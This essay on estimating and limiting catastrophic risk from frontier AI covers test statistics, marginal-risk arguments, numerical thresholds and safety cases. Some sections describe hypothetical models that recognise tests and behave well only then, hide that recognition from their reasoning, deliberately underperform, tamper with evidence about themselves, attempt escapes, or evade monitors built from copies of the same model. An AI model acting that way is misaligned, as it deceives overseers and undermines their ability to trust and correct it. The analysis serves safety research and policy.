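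Developers can't list everything that could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. If a company lists ten scenarios and gives each a 0.1% chance, the total is about 1%, but only for those ten. If an employee thinks of an eleventh, the estimate goes up even though the world is no more dangerous.

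Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team should write detailed scenarios and that insurance experts should separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Such exercises can reduce the number of unforeseen risks, but nobody can know whether any remain.

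### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model passes all of 3,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%, which would still allow 1,000 failures in a million uses.

After *n* tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Three million such tests would lower that limit to one in a million, but no number of tests would lower it to zero. How much this matters depends on the type of failure. A company can tolerate 1,000 rude answers, but even one successful escape attempt might be unacceptable.

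The tests also have to be independent. If a team writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, it has 3,000 questions but perhaps only 30 independent tests. Even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could be nearly 10%.

Tests must also resemble real use, which is difficult when people keep finding new uses for a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on long tasks inside the company and failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. OpenAI could learn from these failures because they were small.

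Small risks also add up. If each release has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 20 releases is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep that chance below 1%, a developer would have to keep the risk of each release below about 0.05%. Twenty releases might not take long, since OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only a month after GPT-6 Astra.

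The 18% figure is too high if the releases share the same danger. For example, there might be a 1% chance that a company's whole approach to alignment is wrong, in which case its first powerful model will cause a disaster. If the first model does no harm, the later ones are safe too, and the total risk stays at 1%. But a developer can't easily tell from a good record which situation it is in, because even if every release carried a separate 1% risk, there would be an 82% chance of getting through all 20 without a disaster.

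### Models that recognise tests

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only when its input looks like a test. This could happen without any secret plan, if the model learned in training to be cautious when a dilemma looks artificial.

The table shows how much evidence of safety 3,000 passed tests provide if a model always behaves well in tests it recognises and behaves in the rest as it would in real use.

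| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that count | Possible failure rate | Possible failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| All | 0 | No limit | No limit |

The developer doesn't know which row applies. It can check the model's written reasoning for signs that the model recognised the test, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models notice they are being tested, and to set limits beyond which work must stop. This is a sensible precaution, but it covers only the recognition that developers can measure.

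Training can make the problem worse. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, warns that a company that penalises the bad behaviour it sees, and trusts the model once that behaviour stops, may teach the model to wait until it can misbehave successfully. Test results would improve whether the model had become safe or had only learned to wait.

In its policy, Anthropic also says it expects to be able to argue that its models won't carry out serious sabotage, but that it can't guarantee this for a technology that may increasingly detect and manipulate tests. It adds that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments. People would then have to consider whether the models had tampered with the evidence about themselves.

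### Stopping and the risk from others

A developer that permanently stops building models removes the action risk from those it would have built, but not the inaction risk. Karnofsky points out that a company willing to go ahead when a careful one has stopped may well be less careful. The world's risk would reach zero only if every developer were perfectly safe, including secret projects and companies that don't exist yet. No single company can bring that about, or inspect enough of the world to confirm it.

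Stopping development is still the only way for a company to be sure that its own next model won't cause a disaster. If it builds the model, it accepts a risk of doing terrible harm in return for a benefit that depends on how its rivals, customers and governments respond.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory offers him a job developing them, and if he refuses, it will hire someone more enthusiastic about the work. If only the consequences matter, George should probably take the job and work slowly. Williams thought this reasoning missed the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves.

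George would at least be filling a post that already exists. The founders of a new AI company add another laboratory to the race, so the argument that somebody else would do the work anyway is weaker for them than for George.

A careful company's refusal to build frontier AI would be little comfort to the victims of a catastrophe caused by another developer. That refusal would be hard to defend if the company could almost certainly have prevented the disaster at little risk, but no company is in that position. The smaller and less certain the benefit of building, the stronger the case for staying out to avoid causing the harm oneself. A company that stays out can still test other companies' models or campaign for a halt.

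### People who never agreed to the risk

Airline passengers accept a small risk when they buy a ticket. People who live near a nuclear power station may not have chosen it, but a public authority has usually licensed the station and can close it. American developers need no such licence to train a frontier model, even though a catastrophe could kill people who have never used AI and live in countries with no say over the developer.

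Companies can sometimes make up for a lack of consent by paying for the damage. thezvi thinks some expected interference with other people's computers would be acceptable if OpenAI could afford to pay for all the damage and did so. This wouldn't work after a global disaster, because no company could compensate everyone and there might be nobody left to compensate.

Requiring everyone's permission wouldn't work, because a single person could then block any new technology. People who might have lived longer because of AI haven't agreed to a delay, either. A more realistic standard is that a legitimate public body should decide, with good information about the risk.

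OpenAI accepts much of this in principle. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes its view that any move to AI that improves itself without human involvement must depend on "informed democratic choices". According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI also thinks society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but it doesn't say how anyone would enforce that decision. Meanwhile, OpenAI decides for itself how powerful its next model will be, and the public can't make an informed choice without the evidence that companies have cut from their reports.

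In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had safeguards approved by a third party. He argued that OpenAI itself admitted the technology could threaten human survival, and had practically asked the government to stop it. OpenAI answered that it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry. A court order against one company would protect people from that company's models but leave them exposed, without their consent, to its rivals' models.

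### Estimates of success

A few people have tried to estimate the chance that a careful developer would avoid a catastrophe, though nobody has measured it. The forecaster Eli Lifland and a co-author considered Magma, Karnofsky's imaginary company with a lead of six months to two years. Their ranges for the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI together run from 10% to 78%.

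That wide range combines two opinions. Lifland's best guess was 25%, and he thought he might settle anywhere between 10% and 50% after a few months of full-time study. His co-author's best guess was 56%, with a range of 42% to 78%. The ranges describe how much each of them might change their mind, not the results of any experiment.

Lifland reached 25% by adding up four ways in which Magma might succeed:

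- an unforeseen theoretical insight (10%)
- a mathematical theory of how intelligent agents work (5%)
- a patchwork of practical methods that turns out to be enough (5%)
- using AI to find a model's goals inside it and replace them with better ones (5%)

His co-author estimated a 10–60% chance that, without months of extra work, AI would try to do what people intended. If it didn't, Magma would have a 50% chance of having AI assistants good enough to help. Magma's chance of avoiding disaster would then be 50–90% with those assistants and 10% without them. Using the middle of each range gives 0.35 + 0.65 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 61%. The co-author's model, which used the full ranges, gave 56%.

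These figures are weak evidence. No earlier cases exist to check them against, and the two forecasters' estimates for the same scenario differed by more than a factor of two. The co-author also assumed for simplicity that an AI that tried to do what people intended would be enough to prevent extinction, and warned that readers tend to take scenarios like this too seriously.

The estimates are still useful evidence of what two well-informed people believed. They gave Magma a longer lead than any real company can rely on, and neither thought it would be close to safe. The most optimistic end of their range was a 22% chance of catastrophe.

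They also asked what would happen if half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. Lifland expected this to reduce the chance of success by about 3% in relative terms, or less than one percentage point. His co-author expected a reduction of 0.4%. Lifland thought the outcome depended mostly on how hard alignment turned out to be, which no developer can choose.

### What "low risk" means

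Developers usually describe their own risk in words. Anthropic publishes a system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety, with each major model. In 2026 it rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5.

These words express Anthropic's judgement of the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards, without weighing it against the model's benefits. Version 3.0 of its policy gives no number for either word.

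The change from "very low" to "low" doesn't prove that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than Opus 5. Anthropic had made the same change for misaligned models in its August Risk Report, between the two releases. A company may use a stronger word because a model has become more capable, or because the company has found a flaw in its safeguards or become less sure of its tests.

Readers can also interpret the words very differently. One might take "low" to mean one in 10,000, while another might think it means one in 100. Over 20 independent releases, the first would expect a total risk of 0.2% and the second 18%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a risk of one in 100 means an average of 80 million deaths. Anthropic could avoid some confusion by publishing a range of probabilities, even a wide one, and explaining what would change it.

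### Numerical limits

No dangerous industry achieves zero risk, so regulators set a level they will tolerate. In aviation, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The American nuclear regulator uses a guideline of one serious core accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. If 400 reactors each only just met that guideline, there would be about a 4% chance of such an accident somewhere each year.

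To check whether an airliner meets its limit, engineers test its parts and calculate how failures could combine. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Engineers can't rely on test flights alone, because by the 3/*n* rule they would need three billion hours without a disaster, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years.

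OpenAI protects its models with several layers of safeguards for a similar reason. If three independent layers each miss one attack in 100, only one in a million will get past them all. But AI safeguards may not be independent. If a company uses copies of the same model to do the work and to watch for misbehaviour, the same fault could cause one copy to misbehave and the other to miss it. In the worst case, three layers would stop no more attacks than one.

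In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered how numerical limits could work for AI. A risk threshold directly sets how much risk is too much. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold, the kind used in if-then commitments, refers only to what a model can do.

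They preferred risk thresholds in principle but thought nobody could yet estimate the risks reliably enough. They advised companies to choose a risk threshold, use it to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those for everyday decisions. They thought regulators rather than companies should eventually decide how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose a regulator tolerates a one in 10,000 chance each year that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack. A company estimates that 100 people a year will try to use its model for this, that its filters will miss 1% of them, and that 1% of those who get help will succeed. The annual risk is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1%, which is 100 times the limit. To meet the limit, the filters could miss only one person in 10,000. But if 1,000 people try and 10% of those who get help succeed, even the improved filters would leave a risk of 1%.

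OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but sets no threshold for how likely that harm may be. Other developers have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these policies as meant to keep risks at an acceptable level, but the companies decide what level is acceptable.

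OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would base industry limits partly on perplexity, a measure of capability based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that before crossing the first limit, developers would have to show they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges two problems with it. Companies' scores are hard to compare, and they don't reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without coming closer to the limit. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

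### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case needs to show only that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A model that is safe on an isolated computer, for example, may not be safe with access to the internet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly describes the aim as showing that a system is "acceptably safe", which is a more modest goal than zero risk. A developer can make a safety case without reducing everything to one number.

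*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) identifies four kinds of argument a developer could use. Each can fail in a different way.

| Argument | What the developer has to show | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried | The model hid an ability, or someone later finds a better way of using it |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model if it tried | There is a gap in the safeguards that nobody has found |
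| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't | The model behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Trusted AI advisers | Reliable AI systems judge the model to be safe | The advisers have the same faults as the model |

Inability is the easiest argument to make, but it stops working as models improve. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, deliberately do badly on tests and undermine monitoring. For a model like that, the developer has to argue instead that it can control the model or that the model is trustworthy.

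OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of AI capability brings complications nobody has seen before.

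IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the proposal, the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have a veto that could stop a training run. In their performance reviews, senior managers would answer for the safety case and any incident. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically. Developers would also keep records of their AI agents' actions in a form the agents couldn't alter.

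These are useful rules, especially the automatic pause, which works even if everyone is asleep or reluctant to interrupt the run. But all three people with a veto work for the company, and The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They don't cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

thezvi thought the proposal was far better than existing practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was uneasy about its reliance on lists of known risks, which is close to the problem Carpenter and colleagues describe. He also wanted companies to treat an attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. Otherwise, a developer might count ten blocked escapes as evidence that its controls work and overlook what they suggest about the model.

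By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. OpenAI admits in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on isolating and monitoring its models. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. This argument for safety rests mainly on control, and it weakens when OpenAI releases a model, because customers want the model to use the internet and act on their behalf.

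### When every developer counts only its extra risk

A developer that can't make a good enough safety case may argue instead that its rivals' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's policy allows this argument and treats the risks from other companies' systems as unavoidable.

Even if the argument is correct for one company, the result can be disastrous when five companies follow it. If an attacker tries all five companies' models, and each has an independent 60% chance of giving the help needed, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If the attacker then has a 10% chance of success, the total risk of a successful attack is about 9.9%.

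If one company withdrew its model, the attacker would still have a 97.4% chance of getting help from the other four, and the risk would be 9.7%. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its model adds only about 0.15 percentage points to the risk. These five figures add up to less than 0.8 points, although the five models together cause the whole 9.9%.

The same reasoning discourages each company from improving its safeguards. If one of them cut its chance of helping the attacker from 60% to 10%, the total risk would fall by only about 0.13 points, and its managers might conclude that the work wasn't worth the money. If all five did it, the risk would fall from 9.9% to 4.1%, so together they could avoid much of the risk that looks unavoidable to each company alone.

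The baseline can also rise with each release. If each new model may add half a percentage point to the risk from the models that already exist, twenty releases can each stay within the limit while together raising the risk from 1% to 11%. Measuring every model against a fixed point, such as the world before any of these models existed, would prevent this.

Anthropic has rules to stop its managers from using the marginal-risk argument too easily. If the company considers the absolute risk from the industry's models high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

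These rules should make it harder for Anthropic to hide a high absolute risk behind a low marginal one, and the company promises to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk. But the Board and the Trust have no authority over the other four companies in the example. They could all agree that the total risk was far too high and still conclude, correctly, that withdrawing Anthropic's model would barely reduce it.

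A regulator could set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the developers. If it accepted a total risk of 1%, each of five developers could pose about 0.2%, and none could justify a higher figure by citing the risks the others pose. Such small risks would be difficult to measure, and a sixth developer could join only if the others reduced their shares. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the relevant frontier developers, under rules that different countries try to keep consistent.
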